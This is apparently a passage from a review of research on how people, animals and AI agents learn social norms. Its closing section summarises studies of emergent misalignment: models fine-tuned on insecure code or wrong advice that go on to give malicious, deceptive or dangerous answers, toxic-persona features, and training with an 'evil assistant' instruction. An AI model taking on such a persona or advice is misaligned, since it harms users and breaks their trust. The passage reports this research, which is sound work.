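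Their example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow, and keep finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine of them, shooting most of their game with a shotgun. A machine that used inverse reinforcement learning to work out what the arrows are for might keep the steps that make an arrow fly well and drop the rest, which would break the group's norms. The clearest sign that these are norms is that the Awá mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers. He does not socialise with the rest of the village.

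To show what such rules could do for a group, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated members who already know the rules but not how many of the others will enforce them. Members meet in pairs. An outsider is about to break a rule, with one member as the potential victim, and holds back only if the other member is a punisher, someone who enforces the rules. If the rule is important, the potential victim gains 1 if the other member is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the potential victim neither gains nor loses. Punishers give up a small amount each time to show that they are punishers. Membership is worth having if more than half of the group are punishers, and any member can leave permanently.

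Each member estimates the share of punishers as

α / (α + β),

adding 1 to α after meeting a punisher and 1 to β after meeting a non-punisher. In a stable group where 60 per cent are punishers, members start with α = 30 and β = 20. Meeting one non-punisher barely moves their estimate, from 0.60 to 0.59. Silly rules are then a pure cost, and groups with more of them shrank and collapsed more often.

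The researchers then gave members the same starting estimate but much less confidence in it (α = 1.2, β = 0.8). Seeing a single non-punisher now lowers the estimate to 0.4, so a member may leave a group worth staying in. If 90 per cent of interactions concern silly rules, members see nine extra cases for every important one, and risk only the cost of signalling in them. When this cost was low, about three-quarters of these groups still existed after some 250 important interactions per member, with an average of 50 of their original 100 members. Groups with fewer silly rules that survived had lost most of their members. When the share of punishers had actually dropped to 40 per cent, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members.

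A newcomer therefore cannot infer from a rule's enforcement that breaking it causes harm. A learner that treats all enforced rules as equally important will choose badly when it cannot keep them all, because it should break the dress code before the speed limit. It may also expect dress codes to vary as little from place to place as speeding rules do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open whether machines that never enforce silly rules would deprive people of useful information about how well a group is maintaining its rules.

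### Practice at punishing

Silly rules may also help a group learn to punish. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained populations of 12 agents, eight at a time, to gather berries worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, when it cuts the value of later berries to 1 point. By then an agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it is unlikely to work out which one poisoned it.

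The researchers compared three versions of the game: one with no taboos, one in which eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and one in which eating a particular harmless berry was taboo as well. An agent that breaks a taboo is marked by a change of colour that the other agents can see but it cannot. An agent that is zapped loses 35 points. The attacker loses 20 points if the target is unmarked and gains 15 if it is marked, so even a justified punishment leaves the group 20 points worse off.

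Without rules, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With a taboo, they did, because punishment followed much sooner than illness. The group ended up better off despite what it lost through punishing. In the middle of training, groups with an additional, pointless taboo earned the most.

The order in which agents learned suggests why. They first stopped zapping unmarked agents, then got better at zapping marked ones, and only later began to avoid the taboo berries. A second taboo leads to more violations early on, which gives agents more practice at zapping violators. Agents can use that skill to enforce any taboo, but they have to learn to avoid each colour of berry separately. Köster and colleagues checked this by putting single agents in a room that was empty except for one object. Agents trained with both taboos were quicker to zap a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous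 berry than agents trained with one.

Other evidence is weaker. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more early in training spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79), but the correlation was −0.39 among populations with both taboos, which could be due to chance. The researchers also chose which berries were taboo and rewarded agents for punishing, so the experiment does not show how taboos or punishment would arise.

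In this game, sanctions work almost entirely as a motive. An agent learns to avoid a berry by being punished for eating it, and it experiences the same punishment whether the taboo protects it or is pointless. It would presumably start eating both berries again if the others stopped punishing it and it had time to relearn.

### A norm to learn in 200 steps

The agents in these simulations trained for hundreds of millions of steps, but a delivery robot would have to learn a café's rule within a few visits. *NormGym* gives its newcomers 200 steps. Li and colleagues divide their 50 arbitrary norms into four families. Access norms restrict where agents may go, and include bans on each of a café's three exits. Procedure norms restrict how or when agents move, for instance by allowing them to move only on even-numbered turns. Coordination norms prescribe the shape of the queue at the counter. Allocation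 norms share out seats, doors and space, for instance by assigning a different exit to each shirt colour.

All the learning takes place in the café. At each step the newcomer receives a picture of the scene, with a red cross on any agent that has just broken the norm, and a list of positions. It earns 10 points for each of two goals, such as reaching a seat and then leaving. It loses 0.1 points per step, 5 for causing a collision and 20 for a violation, so a single violation cancels out both goals. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are always sanctions to see. After each step, the model records its best guess at the norm and its confidence in it.

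Li and colleagues then fix the final guess and run six test episodes for each norm, three in the café and three in a different building, such as a bank or a library. An episode counts as a success if the newcomer reaches both goals without a single violation. These are the success rates in the café, in per cent:

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
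| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best human performance per norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

The human figures are based on only the best performance on each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a selection of 25, so about four people attempted each one. The 88 per cent therefore shows that people can solve most of these problems, but not how often a typical person would. It is not directly comparable with the models' figures, which are averages over every episode.

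The models had little trouble with the errands themselves, and Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7 per cent of its goals. What it learned carried over fairly well to other buildings, where its success rate fell to 51.3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell to 40.7 per cent.

Penalties alone taught much less. Li and colleagues also trained two conventional reinforcement learners from scratch, with a million steps of practice on each norm. Without penalties for violations and collisions, these learners reached nearly all their goals in the café. With penalties, they reached only 11 and 16 per cent of their goals, and succeeded without a violation in 8 and 13 per cent of episodes. They spent more than half their steps waiting, which avoids penalties even when a learner doesn't know what they are for. In about a fifth of the test episodes, they only waited.

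### Whose mistakes the models learn from

The language models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking norms and being penalised. They still learned mainly from their own violations rather than from watching others.

In the café, people let half of all violations pass, so one unpunished near-door exit lowers the probability of a rule only from 0.5 to 0.34. In *NormGym*, every violation gets a red cross at once, so a learner that knew this could have rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's nonexistent distance rule after a single unpunished move that broke it. The instructions explain what a cross means but not that every violation receives one, so a cautious model might want several examples. Caution hardly justifies keeping the rule through 173 contrary moves, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

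The set-up may explain part of the preference for first-hand evidence. The model's written memory covers the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps at which the model itself received a penalty. A cross on another agent appears only in the picture for that step and is then lost unless the model mentions it in its reasoning or its guess. A model can therefore still read about its own violation from 60 steps ago, but probably not about one it saw another agent commit then. Logging every agent's violations in the same way would show how much of the asymmetry comes from the models.

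Like the constraint learners, the models also inferred rules that did not exist. Li and colleagues split each final guess into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. Of the rules in Claude Opus 5's guesses, 43 per cent had no basis in the norm and another 29 per cent only repeated the instructions. In one case the model correctly described a queue that bends to the left, then added an exit route and several areas to avoid. Nobody punishes an agent for obeying a prohibition that doesn't exist, so a learner can keep such rules indefinitely.

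After fine-tuning, the small model was fairly good at recognising violations from a record of events, but it could seldom use that skill to find a norm for itself. Li and colleagues trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The version trained on both actions and judgements judged other agents' moves correctly 83.6 per cent of the time on the new norms, up from 53.4 per cent before training, where guessing would score 50. Yet it succeeded in only 7 of 51 episodes (13.7 per cent) in the full test, and a version trained on judgements alone never succeeded.

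### Telling the norm from a habit

A newcomer could also do well in these tests by copying whatever everybody does. Li and colleagues checked for this by giving all the background agents a habit that nobody enforced. The habit was leaving by the same door when the norm concerned movement, and pausing after every step when it concerned access or the sharing of space.

The two norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol lost its perfect record were both bans on a particular door, as in the café example. The main text of the paper reports that the model never mistook the habit for the norm, but the appendix describes one failure that is less reassuring. When the bottom door was forbidden, the model interpreted the others' pauses as queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door. It may not have stated the habit itself as the norm, but it based its norm on the habit. The test also covers only norms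 that the model had already shown it could find. The model might be more likely to mistake a habit that everybody shares for the norm when the real norm is harder to spot.

Wynn and colleagues found far more copying in a setting where sanctions are less informative. In their study, a newcomer joins a group of language models discussing difficult exam questions. The members share their reasoning only with those who follow a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol or replacing "and" with an invented word. A newcomer that breaks the norm receives only the reply "No response." Individual members also have their own quirks, which nobody enforces.

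A memory of earlier discussions was not enough for the newcomer to learn the norms, even with a leading model. Wynn and colleagues then added modules that edit the newcomer's messages to fit what the group seems to expect. The better a module followed the norm, the more quirks it tended to copy, and many modules reproduced the quirks more often than the norm. One module wrote a rule that required the correct symbol but also a second symbol and two words that were quirks. Modules designed to attend to sanctions still copied quirks, though somewhat less.

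Exclusion of this kind penalises omissions but never unnecessary additions. A message with the right symbol gets an answer whether or not it also includes three quirks. A newcomer can discover that a quirk is unnecessary only by leaving it out, so one that copies everything never finds out. In *NormGym* the model was less likely to keep copying an unnecessary habit, because it could skip the habit from the start and see that no cross appeared.

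Wynn and colleagues tried to discourage copying by limiting messages to 200 words and giving members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet. With the best of the models they used in the modules, norm-following and correct answers both fell by more than half. Because they introduced the word limit and the quirks together, the limit itself may have caused some of the drop.

### Cleaner than real disapproval

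Sanctions in *NormGym* are public, immediate and always correct, and each community has one norm that never changes. The background agents are scripted to take the most efficient permitted route, which makes them more predictable than people. Real newcomers lack these advantages, so success in the benchmark would not guarantee success in a café. The scores are also already dated, because newer models have replaced the ones that Li and colleagues tested.

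Delay alone could make the norm in the café example much harder to learn. Customers might say nothing to the robot at the door, and one might complain to the owner the next morning. The robot would then have to work out which of the previous day's deliveries caused the complaint, and whether the problem was the door, the speed or the size of the parcel.

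## How people combine copying, reading goals and reading rules

People learn rules like the café's from delayed complaints and disapproving looks, and they use more than one method. A tourist at a ticket machine may press the same buttons as the person in front, or work out what that person wanted and find a quicker way to get it. The tourist may also notice that everyone stamps their ticket before boarding and conclude that this is required.

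*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) defines imitation as copying something of the form of another's action, and emulation as reproducing the action's result without copying its details. Behavioural cloning is imitation in this sense. Emulation is closer to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), since the learner picks up something like a goal and finds its own way to reach it. An emulator in the café would notice that customers end up outside, and would leave by the near door.

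### A box with a useless hole

In Horner and Whiten's experiment, a demonstrator used a stick to get a reward out of two boxes, one opaque and one transparent. With each box, the demonstrator first removed a bolt from the top and pushed the stick into the hole beneath, where it hit a barrier and achieved nothing. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front, pushed the stick in there and pulled out the reward. Anyone watching the transparent box could see the barrier stop the stick.

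Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda tried to get food out of both boxes, and 16 Scottish nursery children aged 3 and 4 tried to get a sticker. Half of each group started with the opaque box. The table gives the median percentage of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole:

| | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59 | 6 |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8 | 0 |
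| Children, opaque box first | 71 | 80 |
| Children, clear box first | 80 | 75 |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when they couldn't see what it did, and almost stopped once they could. Those that began with the clear box mostly skipped the step with the opaque box too, so they probably remembered the barrier. In separate tests, the chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that could not, which suggests that they understood why the top hole was useless. They could also copy details. Chimpanzees that had seen the demonstrator lift the door lifted it in a median of 96 per cent of their own openings, compared with 33 per cent for those that had seen the demonstrator slide it.

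The children used the top hole whether or not they could see the barrier. This made them less efficient, but the same tendency would help them in the café, where the near door is in plain view and the longer walk seems unnecessary. A learner that drops whatever seems unnecessary will break the rule there, while one that copies everything will follow it without knowing it exists.

The experiment was small, with six chimpanzees in each order. Both species also watched a human, which may have favoured the children. *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005) reports a similar difference between the species. But *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee* questions the general view that children imitate and chimpanzees emulate, because chimpanzees in later experiments copied local traditions.

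Children also copy selectively. *What's Special about Human Imitation* describes an experiment in which 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light with her forehead. If her hands were free, the infants used their foreheads too. If she was holding a cloth around herself as though she were cold, they used their hands. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* reports that chimpanzees draw the same distinction. An odd action seems worth copying when nothing visible forced it. By the same reasoning, if a customer avoids a nearby door with steps because they are pushing a pram, that gives other people no reason to avoid it.

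### Why children copy steps that do nothing

Psychologists call the copying of unnecessary steps over-imitation, and *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* notes that there are several competing explanations for it. According to the causal confusion account, which *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* summarises, children misunderstand what the useless steps do and copy them automatically. Horner and Whiten doubt this, because in other experiments children of the same age could tell which changes to a device mattered. Simplifying the task by removing the bolt and the door did not stop the copying. But even in the clear box a black tube hid the sticker, so a child could have suspected that the top hole did something out of sight.

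Children may instead copy for social reasons, to please the demonstrator or to be like them. In a pilot study, children told the experimenter that the game was about copying and were eager to show how well they could do it. In the main study, she therefore told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker. She then left the room while a hidden camera recorded them. They copied her anyway, and typically put the bolt and door back before calling her. This is evidence that they weren't performing for an audience, though a child alone may still want to do things the way a friendly adult does them.

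The remaining possibility is that children take the steps as a norm for how one should open the box. If so, they should object when somebody else leaves a step out. A child who wrongly believes the step is needed to open the box might also object, by warning that it won't work. The two explanations can be distinguished only if the other person visibly opens the box without that step.

### Inferring a norm from one action

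Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, tested three-year-olds. An adult took some objects out of a bag and did something arbitrary with them, such as pushing one along the table with a piece of wood. A puppet that had been "asleep" then woke up and got the same result, or nearly the same, by a different method. Some children saw an adult demonstrate the action for them. Others happened to see a stranger at the next table perform it, either on purpose or by accident (with an "Oops!").

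Each child took part in four such tasks, and the researchers counted the tasks in which the child protested at what the puppet did. The second experiment removed any hint that the objects had a proper use. They were rubbish, such as a damaged snail shell, which the adult pulled out of a bin bag and laughed at. These are the average numbers of protests out of four, with 16 children in each group:

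| | Shown to the child | Overseen, on purpose | Overseen, by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from the adult's own bag | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Rubbish from a bin bag | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Some children corrected the puppet after seeing a stranger perform one deliberate action, even though nobody had taught them anything or mentioned a rule. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds readily infer how everyone ought to act from how someone acts. They add that children can't do this with every deliberate action. The action in the experiment had no obvious purpose beyond itself. Children may not infer a rule when the purpose is obvious, as when somebody walks to a door to leave.

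The protests were also fairly rare, and not all of them were clearly about norms. The researchers counted "You should not do it this way!" as a protest, but also "Not like this!" and showing the puppet the original method. They excluded the six children who never corrected or helped the puppet when it made mistakes in simple games before the main tasks. Excluding them may have raised the number of protests overall, but it doesn't explain why children protested less after an accident.

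Scheutz and Little's supermarket learner also infers an obligation from a single action, but it drops the obligation when it sees a different one. The children who protested instead treated the puppet's action as a mistake. Treating a violation as a mistake keeps a learner from dropping a real norm too soon, but it also makes a wrongly inferred norm harder to correct.

### Working out how far a rule reaches

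A learner that knows there is a rule still has to work out what it covers. Suppose the newcomer sees customers rebuke four people for opening the near door. The rule may forbid only opening the door, or it may also forbid leaving it open after somebody else has opened it. Under the wider rule, a robot that finds the door open has to stop and close it.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that people can settle such questions with the size principle, which psychologists also use to explain how children learn words. Lopez (2018), in *Learning Moral Rules*, gives the example of children aged 3 and 4 who hear a new word applied to a Dalmatian. After one Dalmatian, they use the word for dogs in general, but after three, they use it only for Dalmatians. If the word meant "dog", three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence.

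If each example is equally likely to be any of the cases that a hypothesis h covers, the probability of n examples D is

P(D | h) = (1 / size(h))ⁿ.

Suppose the wider rule in the café covers twice as many possible violations as the narrow one. The four rebukes are then 2⁴ = 16 times as likely under the narrow rule. A newcomer that started with no preference between the two rules would give the narrow one a probability of 16/17, about 0.94. It could therefore leave the open door alone, although nobody has told it that this is allowed.

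Lopez suggests that children learn in a similar way to distinguish doing harm from failing to prevent it. Adults may scold a child more for taking another child's cookie than for refusing to share, and a few such cases may be enough for the child to generalise. This is an alternative to the view that humans are born with a moral grammar. Defenders of that view argue that children get too little instruction to learn such fine distinctions.

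The size principle can't be the whole explanation, because people often need less evidence than it requires. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) discusses an earlier finding that people inferred a rule that forbids causing an outcome, but not allowing it, from a single example of somebody deliberately causing it. By the size principle, one rebuke in the café would favour the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols propose that people have already learned that most rules concern what one does, and expect the next rule to be similar.

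### Who has to follow it

The same reasoning applies to whom a rule covers. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) told 480 adults about an island with two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore, for example, a ribbon. Participants saw four ribbon-wearers from one group, each labelled as breaking a rule, then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too. The researchers varied what share of the population belonged to the group the examples came from.

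| Share of the population in the group that supplied the examples | Model: rule covers the other group | Adults who said that it did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | under 1 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 6 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 29 per cent | 48 per cent |

If the rule covered everyone, the chance of four violators in a row all coming from a 20 per cent minority would be about 1 in 600, so the model gives a universal rule a very low probability. Adults' judgements shifted in the same direction as the model's, but adults were much more willing to apply the rule to everyone. Partington and colleagues attribute this to a prior bias towards inclusive rules.

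However, the figures don't fit a leaning shared equally by all participants. To produce the 28 per cent, participants would have to favour inclusive rules by about 240 to 1, and the last figure would then be 99 per cent instead of 48. A mixture of responses fits better. If 28 per cent of answers applied the rule to everyone regardless of the evidence, and the rest followed the model, the three figures would be 28, 32 and 49 per cent. Some participants may have ignored the size of the groups.

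Among 120 children, 7- and 8-year-olds were more likely to limit the rule to one group when the examples came from a small minority. The 5- and 6-year-olds mostly applied it to everyone either way, although how they stated the rule depended somewhat on the size of the group.

This inference could mislead the newcomer. Suppose 80 per cent of those who use the near door are delivery robots, and all four rebukes go to humans. The size principle then favours, by about 600 to 1, a rule that exempts robots over one that covers everyone. But customers may not bother to rebuke a robot. Lopez points out that the inference relies on learners expecting random, representative examples, and people rarely choose at random whom to correct.

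### Objections to rational rule learning

The size principle always favours the narrowest rule that fits the examples. As Partington and colleagues acknowledge, a learner that considered every possible rule equally likely would conclude that the rule covers only the cases it had seen. To generalise, the learner needs something else, such as a prior preference for some rules or a short list of sensible candidates. In the café, the newcomer could reach its answer only because it was already comparing "don't open the door" with "don't let it stand open".

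Nichols develops the theory in his book *Rational Rules*. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, agrees with much of it but points out that many everyday wrongs are failures to act, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. Nichols's theory can allow for wide rules when learners see evidence of them, but May wants it to explain them as fully as the narrow ones. May also suspects that people learn exceptions partly from experience, for example by finding that nobody punishes white lies and that being told one doesn't hurt much.

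Learners also need a policy for actions that no rule mentions. In *Unspoken Rules*, Nichols and Gaus describe two. Under the first, whatever the rules don't forbid is allowed, and under the second, whatever they don't allow is forbidden. Scheutz and Little's learner follows the second, so it would treat a door that nobody had used as forbidden. May reports that people tend to follow the first, and that Nichols thinks people could learn it from the way others teach. For example, someone listing a café's prohibitions would presumably mention the window if it were forbidden.

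### Whose choices to follow

People also learn from others in simpler ways alongside these inferences. *Social Learning via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ortmann, Dutt and Luhmann, 2024) describes an experiment by Najar and colleagues (2020) that compared three accounts of how another person's choices affect one's own. In the first, seeing a choice influences the observer's next decision without changing what the observer thinks of the options. In the second, the observer uses the choice to infer the other person's reward function, as in IRL. In the third, the choice raises the value that the observer puts on that option, much as a small reward would. Najar and colleagues concluded that the third account described people best.

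If the newcomer learned this way, it would find the far door slightly more attractive each time a customer left by it. This effect would last even when the café was empty, whereas an influence on only the next decision would disappear once there was nobody to watch. The newcomer would come to prefer the far door without learning what the customers wanted or whether there was a rule.

Copying other people's choices works best if they want the same things as the learner, and people take this into account. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, had 150 adults collect coloured gems on a grid. Each participant had a reward function that set how many points each colour was worth. They first watched two simulated agents, one that shared their reward function and one that didn't. In the next rounds, participants could see which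 way each agent went but not where the gems were, and 63 out of 72 followed the agent that shared their reward function.

People also extended this trust to new choices. When participants didn't know the values of the new gems, 50 of the 72 copied the same agent in one round and 55 did in the next. Another 78 participants chose between two unfamiliar agents, after seeing one of them make the same choices as the agent that shared their tastes. In the first round 52 copied that agent, but in the second only 41 did, which is no better than chance. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suspect that some participants were curious about the gem they hadn't tried.

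The participants may have thought that one agent was better at the game rather than that it shared their tastes, although the instructions said that the agents were equally capable. In their written explanations, 53 of the 150 participants also mentioned choosing at random. The task favored imitation, because one agent always wanted exactly what the participant wanted.

In the café, a robot in a hurry should watch the customers who are also in a hurry. They share its goal, so their routes are worth copying. Their routes are also the best evidence of a rule, because these customers have the least reason to walk 4 extra steps to the far door. Liking the garden could explain why a customer strolls to that door, but it probably doesn't explain why one runs there.

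### Learning from someone who is still learning

A hurried customer on a first visit may not have found the near door yet. Ortmann and colleagues built a model of an observer that allows for this. Its demonstrator chooses repeatedly between two options and starts out knowing nothing about them. After choosing an option and receiving reward r, the demonstrator updates its estimate Q of that option's value:

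new Q = Q + α(r − Q).

The demonstrator is noisily rational, choosing each option with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is its estimate of the option's value. The learning rate α sets how fast the demonstrator learns, and β sets how reliably it picks the option it thinks is better. The observer infers α, β and the true values of the options.

Suppose A always gives a reward of −10 and B always gives a reward of 10, with α and β both at 0.1. After one reward from B, the demonstrator's estimate of B rises only from 0 to 1, so it will choose B again about 52 per cent of the time. If it knew the true values, it would choose B 88 per cent of the time. An observer that wrongly assumed the demonstrator knew them would conclude from its early, nearly even choices that the options were almost equally good.

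In simulations of 40 choices, the model's estimates of what the demonstrator believed were accurate on average, even with the choice or the reward hidden on 10 of the trials. In another test, the demonstrator kept alternating between the two options regardless of the rewards. The observer still learned what each option was worth, because it could see the rewards, but it could not tell whether the demonstrator was learning slowly or choosing at random.

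Ortmann and colleagues did not test whether people learn this way. Their observer also usually sees the rewards, while nobody can see how much a customer enjoyed leaving by the far door. Watching the same people over time could still help. If regulars still walk past the near door after months of chances to notice it, they probably know it is there.

### Common and right

A learner can correctly work out what people do and why, yet not know whether they are right to do it. People often treat what a group does as what its members should do. Partington and colleagues describe experiments by Roberts and colleagues, who told children aged 3 to 12 that Hibbles eat one kind of berry and Glerks eat another. Most of the children said it was "not okay" for a Glerk to eat the Hibbles' berries, although nobody had mentioned a rule. The wording may have contributed, since "Hibbles eat red berries" can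 sound like it means Hibbles ought to eat them.

Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people use consensus about a moral claim as evidence that it is true everywhere and not just relative to a culture. May reports that Nichols compares this to a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month, then hears people in films call it a summer month and realises that the season depends on where one lives.

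A child who never hears an opposing view has no such clue. Nichols (2026), in *Moral Learning*, notes that parts of Korea forbid marriage between first cousins, while Saudi Arabia permits it. Children in either place may hear almost everyone agree and conclude that their own rule holds everywhere. Consensus is strong evidence only if people reached their opinions separately. If most of them learned the rule from their parents, a thousand people who agree may provide little more evidence than a few families. Common behaviour can be an even worse guide than shared opinion. In Sudan, far more women had undergone genital cutting than supported it.

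People respond to trends as well as to what the majority does. May reports that information about rising rates of vegetarianism reduces how much meat people eat, even though a learner that counted meals would find that most people still eat it. People may infer from a trend that others have found a reason to change.

May's most serious objection to the statistical account is that it relies on what parents or society call a violation, which may not be a good guide to what is wrong. The account also leaves out how people come to reject a rule that everyone around them taught. In the United States, attitudes to gay people improved within a few decades across age groups, ethnic groups and religious denominations, so the deaths of older generations can explain only a small part of the change. May thinks a larger part came from people who discovered that a child, friend or colleague they already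 loved and respected was gay. They could not consistently accept that person's relationship and condemn others like it, and many gave up the rule.

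## How language models pick up traits from the behaviour they are trained on

Language models learn mostly by copying people, and they learn from far more people than any child meets. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) treat this as imitation learning in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy π(x_i | x_0, …, x_{i−1}) gives each token a probability. Training raises the probability of the tokens people wrote, which is behavioural cloning.

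Developers then fine-tune the model on example answers to users' requests. The calculation is the same, except that they usually count only the tokens of the answer.

A language model differs from the café robot in three ways. Its situation includes all the preceding text, so it can in principle represent a norm that depends on history. It observes many kinds of agents, mostly unlabelled, so a page may come from a doctor, a liar, or a novelist writing a liar's lines. And while the robot has a parcel to deliver, the model's only objective at this stage is to predict text, so it has no goal of its own for other people's norms to limit.

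To predict such mixed text well, a model has to infer what sort of person is writing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. A model that had only been pretrained continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference, which requires some representation of his ambitions. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, an example answer is evidence about which character is answering, so training on it can affect answers to quite different questions.

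Suppose the Assistant could be either of two characters. A careful one slips a security hole into code 1 per cent of the time, and a malicious one does so half the time. If the malicious character starts with a probability of 0.01, one insecure example raises it to 0.34 and a second raises it to 0.96. The malicious character also gives dangerous advice about health and money, so a model trained only on the insecure code would start giving such advice. But if the user had asked for insecure code to use in a class, both characters would have supplied it, and the examples would not change the probabilities. Training does not explicitly carry out this calculation, but several experiments have produced similar results.

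### Broad misconduct from narrow examples

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered and named in 2025. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. After fine-tuning on these, OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it did so 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

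*Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that two control models did not show the effect. One was trained on secure code, and the other on insecure code that the user wanted for educational purposes. The second control is more informative because its training data contained insecure code that no longer implied a bad character.

Wang and colleagues then tried eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Models trained on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned, which the researchers defined as showing intent to harm or control people, or promoting illegal or unethical acts. For example, when a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Models trained on correct answers did not become broadly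 misaligned.

The effect also occurs without copying. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and many of the resulting models became broadly misaligned. A score conveys much less information than a written answer, so the researchers infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

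They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Of the 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they examined the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and found 10 that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model's activity caused misconduct, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed misconduct.

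In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination.

A trait acquired this way can also be easy to remove. In Wang and colleagues' tests, further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

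### Doubts about a general evil character

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three more showed it in one of two runs. They saved copies of each model during training. On average, the affected models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task before any misalignment appeared, so stopping early could often prevent it. However, they counted a copy as safe if it did not differ significantly from a model trained on secure code, and such a test can miss a small effect.

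Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, question whether the model takes on a new character. Using the original model's internal activity, they measured how close each of 822 test questions was to the training data. After training, misconduct decreased with distance from that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could be used to predict its scores on particular questions afterwards.

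The format of the examples also mattered. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Advice produced more misalignment than code, and the change of format lowered the rate by an average of 52.5 per cent. Most of the test questions ask for advice or opinions, so they resemble the advice data more closely than the code.

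For comparison, the researchers instructed four models that had not been fine-tuned to be evil. Their misconduct had almost no average correlation with distance (−0.08), compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned versions. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning does not switch on a general evil persona. However, the correlation varied widely between the instructed models, and in one of them it was −0.66. The results are evidence against a complete change of character, but they are compatible with a character that appears more often when a question resembles the training data.

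*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) offers evidence that a model can learn a trait along with a condition for showing it. The paper adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training a model on insecure code. The resulting model behaves normally when the instruction is absent. But telling it "You are evil" brings the misconduct back, and telling it that it writes secure code also does so to some degree.

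Training may also produce more than one trait. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data and compared most models with controls trained on good answers to the same requests. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misconduct could differ widely in what they did wrong. A rise in the overall rate can also reflect a loss of ability rather than a change of character, since a model that has become worse at medicine will give more dangerous advice.

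### Learning from descriptions of AI

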